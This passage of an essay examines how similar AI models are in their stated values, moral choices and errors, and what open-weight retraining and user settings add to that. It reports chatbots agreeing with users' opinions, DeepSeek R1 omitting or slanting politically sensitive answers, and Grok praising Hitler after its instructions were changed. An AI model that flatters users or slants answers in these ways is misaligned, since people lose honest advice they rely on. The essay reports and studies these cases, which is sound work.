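A system that combines many models depends on developers continuing to make different ones. If everyone uses the combined system, those developers lose their users and most of their reason to make their models different. Averaging the models' answers also hides disagreements that users would have learned from, such as when half the models would tell a patient the odds plainly and half would soften them.

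### Whether five large firms would be piecemeal

Even if the market were less concentrated, with five developers each serving several hundred million people, a change to any one of their models would affect more people than most governments rule. That seems far from Popper's cautious adjustments.

Health insurance, one of Popper's examples of piecemeal reform, can cover everybody in a country, but it changes only one institution. A new version of an AI assistant may change the advice people get on work, marriage, money, illness and politics on the same day. Google's own research found that conversations with AI touch on activities that fill 98 per cent of Americans' waking hours, though it also found that use at work was shallow, covering only 21 per cent of tasks in the median occupation that uses AI at all. This breadth makes a new version closer to a utopian programme than to health insurance,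 even if each change is small.

Five assistants would also be a small number of cases to compare, and the cases overlap. Scholars learn a good deal by comparing the health systems of five countries, but patients mostly stay within their own country's system, whereas people who use different assistants share offices and families. A mother who asks Gemini and a son who asks ChatGPT may argue over dinner about what each was told. This helps them notice that the answers differ, but it makes it hard to work out how either assistant affects families, because their family has used both.

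Developers could make their changes more piecemeal without becoming smaller. They could alter one disposition at a time, announce it in advance, keep the previous version available to a random group for a year and publish what happened to both groups. They could then easily restore the old model, but the effects on users would be harder to reverse. The people in Hong Kong still held their altered judgements two weeks after a short conversation. If a man softened the truth for his dying wife on an assistant's advice, restoring the old version after her death would not let him tell her the truth.

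## How far the models of different developers differ in their values

Comparing several assistants helps only if they give different advice. Researchers have looked for differences between models in the values they claim, the choices they make when values conflict, and the reasons they give. These can be inconsistent with each other, as they can in people. For example, a man may rate honesty highly on a questionnaire, lie to his manager the next day, and explain that he was protecting a colleague.

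On most of these measures, models from different developers are similar, often more similar to each other than people are. This similarity is harmless if the models all give good answers, but not if they make the same errors.

### What models say they value

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz divided human values into ten kinds, including benevolence, tradition, power and security. In a questionnaire based on his theory, respondents read forty short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave this questionnaire to five American and five Chinese models and scored each model on the ten values. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' scores, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

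Most pairs of models scored above 0.85. The exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 0.70 with the others. The models gave high scores to self-direction, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and low scores to power, achievement and tradition. A model's country of origin made little difference. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two other questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. It reports that American values persist in the Chinese models.

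The Economist's results, from mid-2026, look more varied. It gave 25 models the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's beliefs in about 100 countries since 1981. Researchers plot the survey's answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional, religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival", a focus on basic collective needs, to self-expression and individualism. The article, titled "Godless hippies", shows the models clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner, far from the populations of most countries. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that most of the models lie in the self-expression half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash lie close together at the far end of self-expression, while two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lie far apart.

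The distance between the DeepSeek models suggests that a model's place on the map does not reflect a settled outlook at the firm that made it. If a developer's models move across the map from one release to the next, users get some variety, but nobody can tell what that developer's approach leads to over time. The map may also exaggerate the distances between models. Its standard version uses only ten survey questions, so a change in one or two answers can move a model a long way. The questions include how happy the respondent is and whether they would sign a petition, and a model's answers to those two have little to do with the advice it gives.

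The language of the question may matter more than the developer. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, put 260 items from the same survey to four models in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped by language more than by model. Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since each of their models had nearly the same value scores in Chinese as in English, with correlations of at least 0.95. Both results can be right, because the answers to single questions can change while the average over several questions stays the same. People ask single questions, though, so a bilingual family might learn as much from asking one assistant in both languages as from asking a second assistant.

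In Smith School of Business' *The Culture Clash with AI Bots*, a researcher who tested the chatbots available in February 2025 says that Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek gave more weight to following rules, while others leaned towards self-direction in thought and action. Mistral is French, Claude American and DeepSeek Chinese, so nationality can't explain the grouping. The researcher warns that the team has not repeated the test on newer models.

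### What they choose

Huang and colleagues also tested which responses models chose when asked for advice. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write a response to each one for every Schwartz value. In one request, a separated mother complains that her son's father is taking the boy to his new partner's house without consulting her. The options include insisting on being consulted, proposing a meeting about their agreement, thinking of how much the boy will enjoy a bouncy castle, and reminding the father of the family's traditions. Each model tested received a second set of ten scores, based on how often it picked the response for each value.

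On this test, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. The scores are averages over thousands of cases, so two models could choose benevolence equally often and still give different advice to many families. Some options also sound more sensible than others, and most readers will prefer a proposal to meet and talk to an appeal to family tradition. The average scores of the 47 Americans who took the test correlated with the models' scores at 0.99, but individuals differed widely, with correlations between them from −0.79 to 0.98 across the two tests. Some of that spread is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions, and people gave the same answer to a repeated question just 69 per cent of the time.

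A model's stated values predicted its choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. A model's questionnaire answers were far more similar to a rival model's answers than to its own choices. This weakens any conclusion from The Economist's map, since a model could have an unusual position on it and still give ordinary advice.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, showed ten models from nine providers pairs of imaginary people, each described by one act, and asked which person was morally better. They used these choices to rate each act with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. They then did the same with 160 people described by two acts each. Across the ten models, the ratings of these people correlated at 0.939 on average.

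The models also all preferred someone with one heroic act and one minor wrong to someone with two small kindnesses, even when the ratings of the separate acts added up to the same total. Twenty-five people judged five such pairs and chose the person with the heroic act 62 per cent of the time, while all ten models chose that person every time.

The models' apparent unanimity can't quite be compared fairly with the public's split on this question, because a model's rating sums up many choices, while each person chose once per pair. The average gap behind the quirk was 35 points, which in chess gives the higher-rated player an expected score of only about 55 per cent. Each of the ten models may therefore have leaned only slightly. Most of the people also leaned the same way on all five pairs.

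More people now use models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, as well as for advice. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from ten families on 4,335 tasks in simulated settings. Each task contained an unstated conflict between two values, and another model scored what the agent did. On a scale of five moral concerns, 11 of the 14 models put either care or loyalty first, and ten put either authority or purity last. Two Claude models, the Chinese GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 ranked all five concerns in the same order. On a scale of everyday values, every model ranked privacy in the bottom two.

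Dong and colleagues also found that the same model can show different values when acting as an agent than in conversation, and that the software connecting it to its tools changes the values it shows. A firm that compares two assistants by chatting with them may therefore learn little about how they would handle its customers' files.

Two models could agree about values in general and still differ over whom to trust. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* tests this by having models choose between thousands of pairs of prominent people, companies and countries. Averages can also hide sharp disagreements. Researchers who searched for conflicts within developers' model specifications found many questions on which models disagree.

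### The reasons they give

Two advisers who reach the same verdict for different reasons can still teach a listener something. If one says that a lie is wrong because it hurts someone and another says it is wrong because it breaks a promise, the listener has two arguments to weigh, and they may support different verdicts in another case.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons on 500 short moral cases from people and from seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each gave the same verdict as most people in 88 to 89 per cent of cases. The reasons matched less well than the verdicts, but they differed mainly between people and models, not between different developers' models. The table gives the overlap in reasons, where 1 means both judges gave exactly the same reasons. If one judge cites harm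 and disrespect and another cites harm and dishonesty, they share one of the three principles mentioned, so their overlap is a third.

| Reason given | Two people | Two of the three leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which principles an everyday wrong breaks | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Which principles bear on an excuse | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
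| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In every row of the table, the three leading models resemble one another more than people do. Someone who consults all three would therefore hear a narrower range of arguments than someone who asks three acquaintances.

In one case, a person is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and says no, because they stole the car. All the people and models that judged this excuse rejected it. Two of the three people said the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while all the models reacted to the theft itself and called the excuse morally wrong. In another case, a salesman says he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the people found this reasonable, but the three leading models did not.

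The difference over promises may be more important. When people named principles that bore on an excuse, they cited promise-keeping most often, in 27 per cent of mentions. Models cited it much less and referred more to harm, respect and justice. If models do give promises too little weight, comparing models with each other would hardly reveal it. The evidence is thin, since Machidon and colleagues used only five human judges, all with a Central European background. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict.

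### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known claim that models are all alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as requests for slogans, stories and ideas, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. It scored the similarity of each pair of responses using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. Responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while responses to the same request from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

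Most models wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar responses to each request. On average, these came from about eight different models, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had its own style.

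Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the comparison. A slogan for a religion and an explanation of oxygen will score low for similarity because they have nothing in common, whereas two answers to the same question share a subject, vocabulary and format, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them passed 0.8, the level that had seemed to show convergence.

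Some excess similarity remains. In the original study, 61 per cent of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. However, the figure comes from comparing each model's responses with one another, so it is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models resemble each other. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is close to the new baseline.

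Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that models are varied, and in their test of 15 newer models, 80 per cent of the metaphors about time included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would do so if asked today. The researchers hired people to find out, but dropped the comparison because they suspected that most of the responses came from language models. They also found that asking models for startling, unexpected imagery made the texts much less similar, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline".

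The similarity score can also mislead when it is used to compare moral advice. Two gentle replies to a dying patient would probably score as very similar even if one gave the odds and the other avoided them, which is the difference the patient's family would most want to know about. Two models that give the same advice in different styles could also get a low score.

### Shared errors

Comparing models can't reveal an error that all of them make, so how often they make the same errors matters more than how similar they are overall. This is easiest to study on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, picking among the wrong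 answers at random would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but larger, more accurate models shared many even across developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Accurate models may make the same mistakes partly because they get only the hardest questions wrong, and hard questions often have one especially tempting wrong answer. Sometimes the answer key itself is mistaken, and accurate models are all marked wrong for giving the correct answer. The overlap is therefore less alarming than it sounds, even though people mostly use the best models.

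Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the results depend on allowing for difficulty. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If all the questions are equally hard, both models will be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each has a 60 per cent chance on the rest. Each still scores 80 per cent overall, but they agree on

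0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.76.

The extra eight points come from the difficulty of the questions, not from any similarity between the models. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in data that Kim and colleagues had used, the excess agreement shrank greatly and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

However, the same correction can hide real similarities between models. Researchers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will seem hard, and researchers will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, and it appeared only as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of what the models are responding to can explain away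 any pattern of agreement.

This problem is worse for moral questions. All 14 of Dong and colleagues' agents ranked privacy low. Privacy may have been the lesser concern in those tasks, or all 14 agents may undervalue it. Comparing the agents with one another can't show which is true, however many tasks they do.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose n judges each estimate something with errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Averaging all n estimates is then only as good as averaging the estimates of this many independent judges:

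n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With r = 0.2, five judges are equivalent to 5 / 1.8, or about 2.8, independent judges. With r = 0.85, they are equivalent to 5 / 4.4, or about 1.1, so four of the five add almost nothing. Adding more judges can never raise the result above 1/r, which is 5 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

The 0.85 from Huang and colleagues' questionnaire can't be used as r in the formula, because it is a correlation of value scores and r has to be the correlation of errors. It therefore doesn't show that the world has little more than one independent moral adviser. Suppose there were correct scores for the ten values, with a variance of 9, and that each model reported the correct scores plus random errors of its own, with a variance of 1. The scores of any two models would then correlate at 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, because both were close to the truth. Their errors would be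 unrelated, so r would be 0 and five models would count as five judges. Putting 0.9 in the formula would give 1.1 instead. Conversely, models with very different value scores could share an error, such as overlooking the same group of people.

The formula also describes averaging, whereas a society that compares models mostly wants to notice errors. Suppose each of five models makes 30 per cent of the moral errors it could make. If the errors are unrelated, all five models will share about 0.2 per cent of the possible errors (0.3⁵). Now suppose a fraction r of the possible errors have a cause common to all the models, so that either all five make the error or none does, and the rest are unrelated. The five will then share about 6 per cent of the possible errors if r = 0.2, and about 26 per cent if r = 0.85. With r = 0.85, comparison would miss about 85 per cent of the errors that any one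 model makes, because the other four make them too.

Researchers would need an agreed list of wrong answers to measure r for moral errors, and no such list exists for contested questions. The exam results give some reason to expect that r is well above zero, but they don't provide a value for it.

### Why the models are alike

Developers begin with much the same text because they all collect large parts of the public web, much of which is in English. This may be why Chinese models express American values. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers in different regions may also share methods of preparing data, but stress that they can't identify the causes because developers keep the details of training secret.

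Preference training probably makes the models even more alike. Raters from different firms and countries can push models the same way if they have similar schooling and follow similar instructions. Reward models, the programs that stand in for raters during training, may add to the effect. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred responses, and compared the ratings with reward models' scores. The scores tracked people's ratings less well when responses were of about equal quality, and when people disagreed. So when people like two good answers equally, developers with similar reward models may all train their assistants to avoid the same one.

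Models also learn from each other. A developer can train a new model on a stronger rival's outputs, which is cheaper than collecting human writing, and any developer that gathers recent web pages will pick up text that assistants wrote. *Artificial Hivemind* mentions this kind of contamination as another possible cause of the similarity between models. In that study, DeepSeek-V3 was about as similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to one of Alibaba's models (0.82). This cause makes it especially hard to find errors by comparing models, because a model that has learned from a rival's answers may have learned the rival's mistakes too.

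Commercial and legal pressure would instead affect what models are allowed to say. A bank that buys an assistant for its customers wants one that won't embarrass it, whoever made it, and developers that sell in the same countries face the same courts. Such pressure could make models sound alike in public even if their training had given them different leanings. The studies described here can't separate the effects of this pressure from the leanings that training produced.

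If the likeness between models' values comes from the web text they are trained on, a new developer's model will inherit it whatever the founders believe. If it comes from the raters, a developer could change it fairly cheaply by hiring different people. Researchers could investigate which cause matters most by comparing rival models before and after preference training, but many developers don't release the earlier version.

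### Do the models agree because they are right?

Models may agree about morality because much of it is not in dispute, and such agreement is no more worrying than mathematicians' agreement about prime numbers. Zhang and colleagues' examples include poisoning a neighbour's dog and running into a burning building to save a stranger, which every model would ideally rank the same way. In Huang and colleagues' study, the models' average choices also matched people's almost perfectly, so the models may simply have learned what most people think, and most people may have good reasons for thinking it.

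This reading probably explains much of the agreement. But a model that has learned what most people think has also learned their mistakes. Five assistants trained on British newspapers of 1770 would probably have agreed with one another, and with most of the papers' readers, about the slave trade. The Quakers who gave it up were far from the average, so a model close to the average would not have agreed with them.

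Agreement is also better evidence when people arrive at it separately. If two developers start with the same web pages, hire similar raters and train on each other's outputs, the second model's agreement adds little evidence to the first model's answer. Defenders of the shared view would need to support it as they would if there were only one model, with arguments that survive criticism and reports from the people who live with the results.

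The views most worth checking for shared errors are those that the models share with each other but not with people, such as the low weight they give to promises. The models could be right about some of these. For example, the five Central Europeans may have judged truck salesmen too generously. But critics would need human judges to find such views, because comparing the models only with each other would show no disagreement.

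Variety among models helps moral reform mainly when they differ on questions that thoughtful people dispute, such as how plainly to speak to the dying or how much a grown child owes a parent. A model that approved of poisoning dogs would add variety, but nobody would learn much from it. Averages over thousands of mostly easy cases are a poor measure of differences on the disputed questions, and two models that correlate at 0.99 could still disagree about them.

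## What open models and adjustable value settings add

Rival developers' models resemble each other, but people outside those firms can add variation. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and retrain it to favour different values. Users and business customers can change an assistant they already have through a value setting, which is any control that alters a model's moral disposition without retraining it. A retrained model differs from the original in a known way, so the two are useful to compare, but few people use retrained models. Anyone can use a value setting, but people tend to choose settings that suit them, and their assistant may then never tell them they are wrong.

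### Changing one value and keeping the rest

Outsiders can train a model further, which is called fine-tuning, without repeating the expensive first stage of training. They collect example questions and the kind of answers they want, then train the model on them. This adjusts the model's parameters slightly until it tends to answer that way. A hospice charity might take a model that softens bad news and train it on several thousand conversations in which doctors gave patients the odds plainly. If the training worked, the new model would keep the old one's medical knowledge and writing ability but be more direct with dying patients.

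The charity would then have something close to a controlled comparison, because its two models share nearly everything except the disposition it changed. Claude and Gemini differ in their training text, raters, hidden instructions and customers, so if families who use one have fewer regrets than families who use the other, any of these differences might be the reason. The charity could also assign its models to patients at random and keep both unchanged until the study ended, whereas the developer of a closed model may update it halfway through.

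Open weights also help outsiders find out which part of a product causes its behaviour. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. In DeepSeek's own app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive subjects. People who run the downloaded model avoid those filters and find that it still refuses many of the same questions, so some of the refusals must come from training. Users of a closed model can't separate the effects of filters from those of training.

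### R1 1776

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions that R1 refuses or answers with the Chinese government's line. R1's behaviour on these questions is a moral matter as well as a political one, because it puts the state's reputation ahead of the reader's interest in knowing what happened. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the company trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. eWeek reports that when R1 was asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the chipmaker Nvidia's share price, it made no forecast and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

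Developers can also use the same method to make models refuse to discuss some topics. According to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to keep a list of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

On the download page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages and that the model matches R1 in mathematics and reasoning. If so, Perplexity changed one disposition without changing ability, as in the hospice example. Independent tests partly support this. *R1dacted* (2025) tested R1 1776 on 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored, and R1 1776 censored none of them.

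*R1dacted* also checked accuracy, on 600 of those prompts. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, compared R1 1776's answers with those the researchers had got R1 to give, and judged which were more factual. GPT-4.1 preferred R1's answer in 58 per cent of cases and o3 in 62.5 per cent. If the two had been equally accurate, the figure would usually have fallen between 46 and 54 per cent by chance. In one answer, R1 1776 said the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and had co-written the manifesto Charter 08. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. AI judges also make mistakes, but the retraining may have made the model less accurate on the subjects it was retrained to discuss, and mathematics tests would not have shown this.

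Engineers often compress a model to save memory by storing each parameter less precisely. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that this can change which topics a model refuses to discuss. They tested a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters instead of the full 671 billion, storing each parameter first at 16 bits and then at 8, which halves the memory needed. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit copy refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy apologised and the 16-bit copy described the protests.

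Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model, but an engineer there confirmed that its live service ran the compressed one. Its customers were therefore using a model that behaved differently from the one it had tested. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. One possible reason for the difference in behavior is that retraining changes each parameter only slightly, and rounding during compression can cancel part of the change.

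R1 1776 also refused many requests in Chinese, according to TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. A developer known as xlr8harder tested it with 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, using translations he couldn't check. He did this before Perplexity's fix, so compression may explain some of the refusals. He thought the model refused because much of the Chinese text that models learn from had already been censored. Other developers' models, including Claude, were also less willing to answer in Chinese. Forty thousand prompts may do little to correct a slant found in so much of the original training text.

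A model that answers every question can still mislead. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked R1 in Chinese how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. R1 described the government's swift rescue work and deep sorrow but gave no number. The group then tried an "uncensored" version of a smaller DeepSeek model, because R1 was too big for its computers. It also treated the government as the only reliable source on China. In English, it said that 50 to 60 per cent of people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese and then raised doubts about the figure, but it gave the percentage of people in Britain who identify as Scottish without such doubts.

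The China Media Project didn't test R1 1776, which may be less slanted. But a test that counts refusals would pass a model that answers a question about dead schoolchildren by praising the rescue. That answer would help the bereaved parents, whose complaints Chinese officials suppressed in 2008, no more than a refusal would. To find that kind of error, someone has to know what the answer left out.

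DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction from Perplexity. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports a test by SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit, which put 50 sensitive questions to successive DeepSeek models in Chinese. The December 2024 model fully answered 52 per cent, the original R1 of January 2025 answered 30 per cent, and the May 2025 R1 answered 2 per cent. In English, the May version was slightly more open than its predecessor. The China Media Project thinks DeepSeek's success had brought it closer government attention. Comparing R1 with R1 1776 showed outsiders how much R1 left out, but it gave DeepSeek no reason to change.

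Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a later attempt by a company called CTGT, which trained its own model on the outputs of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model refused sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China, and CTGT expected its own model to pick up some of this behaviour. CTGT reports that the censorship can be undone. American companies that want to build on cheap Chinese models have a reason to believe this, because it would help them. Given the experience with R1 1776, it would be sensible to test such a model in Chinese, in compressed form, and for what it omits as well as what it refuses.

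### Talkie and Apertus

Perplexity changed a model near the end of its training, but talkie differs from other models from the start. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court judgments (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same design and amount of computing. The download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

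The pair could help test whether today's models are alike because they learned from the same web pages. Of the 25 models that took The Economist's survey of values, Talkie was the only one that differed notably from the rest, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. Its answers were markedly more conservative, though still less traditional than the prevailing values in some Latin American and African countries. This suggests that training on different text produces different values. But the other models were far more capable than Talkie, and a weak model may answer a questionnaire erratically, so comparing Talkie with its twin would be fairer.

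Even the twin isn't a perfect match for Talkie, which scores lower on standard tests. Leaving out questions about things unknown in 1930 removes only about half the gap. Poor transcription of old print may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from machine-transcribed old texts as from the same texts transcribed by people.

Some modern influence also reached Talkie. Later documents got through the filter, so it can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. Its makers taught it to converse from etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, then used one Claude model to judge its answers and another to supply practice conversations. They accept that this shaped its behaviour. If it also affected Talkie's values, it probably made them more modern, and without it Talkie might have looked even more conservative.

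Talkie is useful because its errors are likely to differ from those of the other models, even though few people would want its advice on marriage or race. When Talkie and Claude agree, they can't both have picked up the view from the recent web, unless it leaked into Talkie's training data. Claude will often have the better reasons when they disagree, but perhaps not always. For example, today's models cite promise-keeping less than people do when they judge excuses. If Talkie cited it more often than its twin did, that would suggest the neglect of promises came from the newer text, and critics would have a reason to ask whether the change was an improvement.

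*Model Plurality* argues for differences at every level, from data and design to training methods and the market, so that new values can emerge. On this view, distributing existing values among otherwise similar models isn't enough. Talkie shows that changing the data can make a large difference, although the values it brings in are old.

Switzerland's Apertus is a more practical alternative. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built it, and EPFL's *Apertus*, which announced the first version, promises open access to the model's design, parameters, training data and methods. About 40 per cent of the training text is in languages other than English, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. For sensitive topics, the team wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" based on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building,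 and used another language model to check answers against it. In USI's *Apertus*, Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs a Swiss AI institute, says the team wanted answers that fit the principles of Swiss democracy.

Apertus's charter doesn't guarantee that its advice will differ from other models'. The model that checks its answers may share other models' tendencies, and "neutrality" could mean the same cautious summary of both sides that most assistants already give. Consensus-building is an odd value for a model that is supposed to add dissent, though a Swiss consensus may differ from a Californian one. Apertus helps more with comparing models. If it gives odd advice about ageing parents, a critic can search its training data and charter for the cause. Critics of R1 can't do the same, because DeepSeek released its parameters but not its training data.

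Public funding also frees the Apertus team from having to please customers. When the supercomputing centre CSCS announced Apertus 1.5 in July, it promised regular updates over the coming years (CSCS, 2026). But The Decoder reported that the first version's larger model generally performed worse than the leading open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones, so someone with a hard question about their mother's medication has good reason to use a stronger model.

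### How far altered models reach

Ball and Hackemann note that outsiders who retrain models have far fewer resources than the original developers and reach far fewer people. Perplexity's download page showed 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in a month. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one company may serve thousands of people from a single copy and a hobbyist may never open theirs. But even DeepSeek's own assistant, which runs on open-weight models, has only a few per cent of the market. According to *R1dacted*, academic researchers lack the resources to retrain a model of R1's size, so universities would mostly have to study small models or rely on what companies release.

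A few users are enough to expose an error that is visible in a model's answers. One journalist with a copy of R1 1776, for example, can show the public what R1 leaves out. But some errors show up only in people's lives, as might happen with advice on how much to sacrifice for a parent. Finding those requires tracking, for years, many people who took the advice. No one has studied the users of any altered model described here in this way. Open models can therefore help people a good deal in comparing answers, but so far they have done little to help people compare the results of following those answers.

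### What users and businesses can change

Adjustable settings could supply the missing audience, because every user of a major assistant has access to them. ChatGPT's users can pick a preset personality and write instructions that apply to all their conversations, and Claude and Gemini accept such instructions too. Most of these controls affect tone, but some affect moral priorities. A patient who writes "tell me the odds plainly, even if I sound frightened" changes how the model weighs honesty against comfort. Assistants that remember earlier conversations may also adapt to people who have never opened the settings.

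Businesses can change more, because they write the system prompt. A hospital could have its assistant leave all bad news to the doctors, and a debating society could have its assistant argue only one side.

Developers set some rules that users and businesses cannot change. Under OpenAI's model specification, the company's fixed rules override a business's instructions, which override a user's. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 lets users ask Claude for harsh criticism and lets businesses ask for one-sided arguments. But it doesn't let businesses make Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or let anyone get Claude's help making biological weapons. Settings can therefore vary only what the developer has left open, so no combination of them will expose a moral error in the developer's fixed rules.

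Users also have to think of a value before they can ask for it. Few people would write "give more weight to promises", because few have noticed that models give promises little weight. Standing instructions are far from Campbell's blind variation, because the people who write them usually have a good idea of what they want to hear.

Many people may never change these settings, because people often keep defaults even when they have a good deal at stake. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that when one American company began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from 49 to 86 per cent, although employees were free to join or leave under either system. If people treat an assistant's settings in a similar way, the developer's default will shape more conversations than users' own choices will.

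Adjustable settings can be easier to compare than rival products because two people with different settings may be using the same model, in which case differences in the advice they get can't be due to its training. But changing a setting can have unintended effects. Ball and Hackemann recount that Grok praised Hitler after Elon Musk's company changed the model's instructions, including one to be more "politically incorrect". Anyone comparing two settings therefore has to check whether anything besides the intended value changed.

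### Learning or only agreement

An assistant can also adapt to its user without any setting, by agreeing with them. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, tested this on five chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. They rewrote 333 opinionated tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism as remarks to a chatbot, and recorded whether each chatbot agreed. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.63 to 6.22.

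Some of this agreement could reflect consistent support for the causes rather than a tendency to please users. Of the 333 remarks, 199 favoured the cause in question and 134 opposed it, so a chatbot that always supported all four causes would have agreed about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed. The most independent chatbot was close to that ratio, but the average was twice as high. Politeness may have contributed, because chatbots sometimes avoided the subject instead of contradicting the user, and those replies counted as neither agreement nor disagreement.

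The average result implies something awkward for anyone who hopes to learn by comparing answers. Leaving out the evasive replies, a chatbot agreed about 75 per cent of the time. Imagine that two sisters hold opposite views on abortion and each puts hers to the same chatbot. If the two replies are independent, the chance that it tells both of them they are right is

0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56.

It would contradict both about 6 per cent of the time. It would side with one against the other in only the remaining 38 per cent of cases, whereas an adviser with a settled view would always do so. If the sisters compared their answers, they would often find differences. But these would come from what each sister had said, so the sisters could not use them to judge which view was better supported.

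These chatbots are old, and two of them were small even then. Newer models may contradict people more readily, but users enjoy flattery, which gives developers a motive to limit this. The problem would remain even if a model never flattered users unless asked, because users can ask for agreement in the settings. A man who believes that grown children owe their parents nothing can set his assistant to agree, and a neighbour who believes they owe weekly visits can do the same. Neither man then hears an objection, even though their assistants express different values.

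It is less clear that this would drive people apart. Nehring and colleagues cite research finding that social media can widen as well as narrow the range of views people encounter, and that echo chambers mostly affect fringe groups. Hewitt and colleagues found that the gap between the parties was no wider after people talked with a model, but their models had not adapted to each user over months. An assistant tuned to a committed partisan could have a stronger effect, and testing that would require following the same people for a long time.

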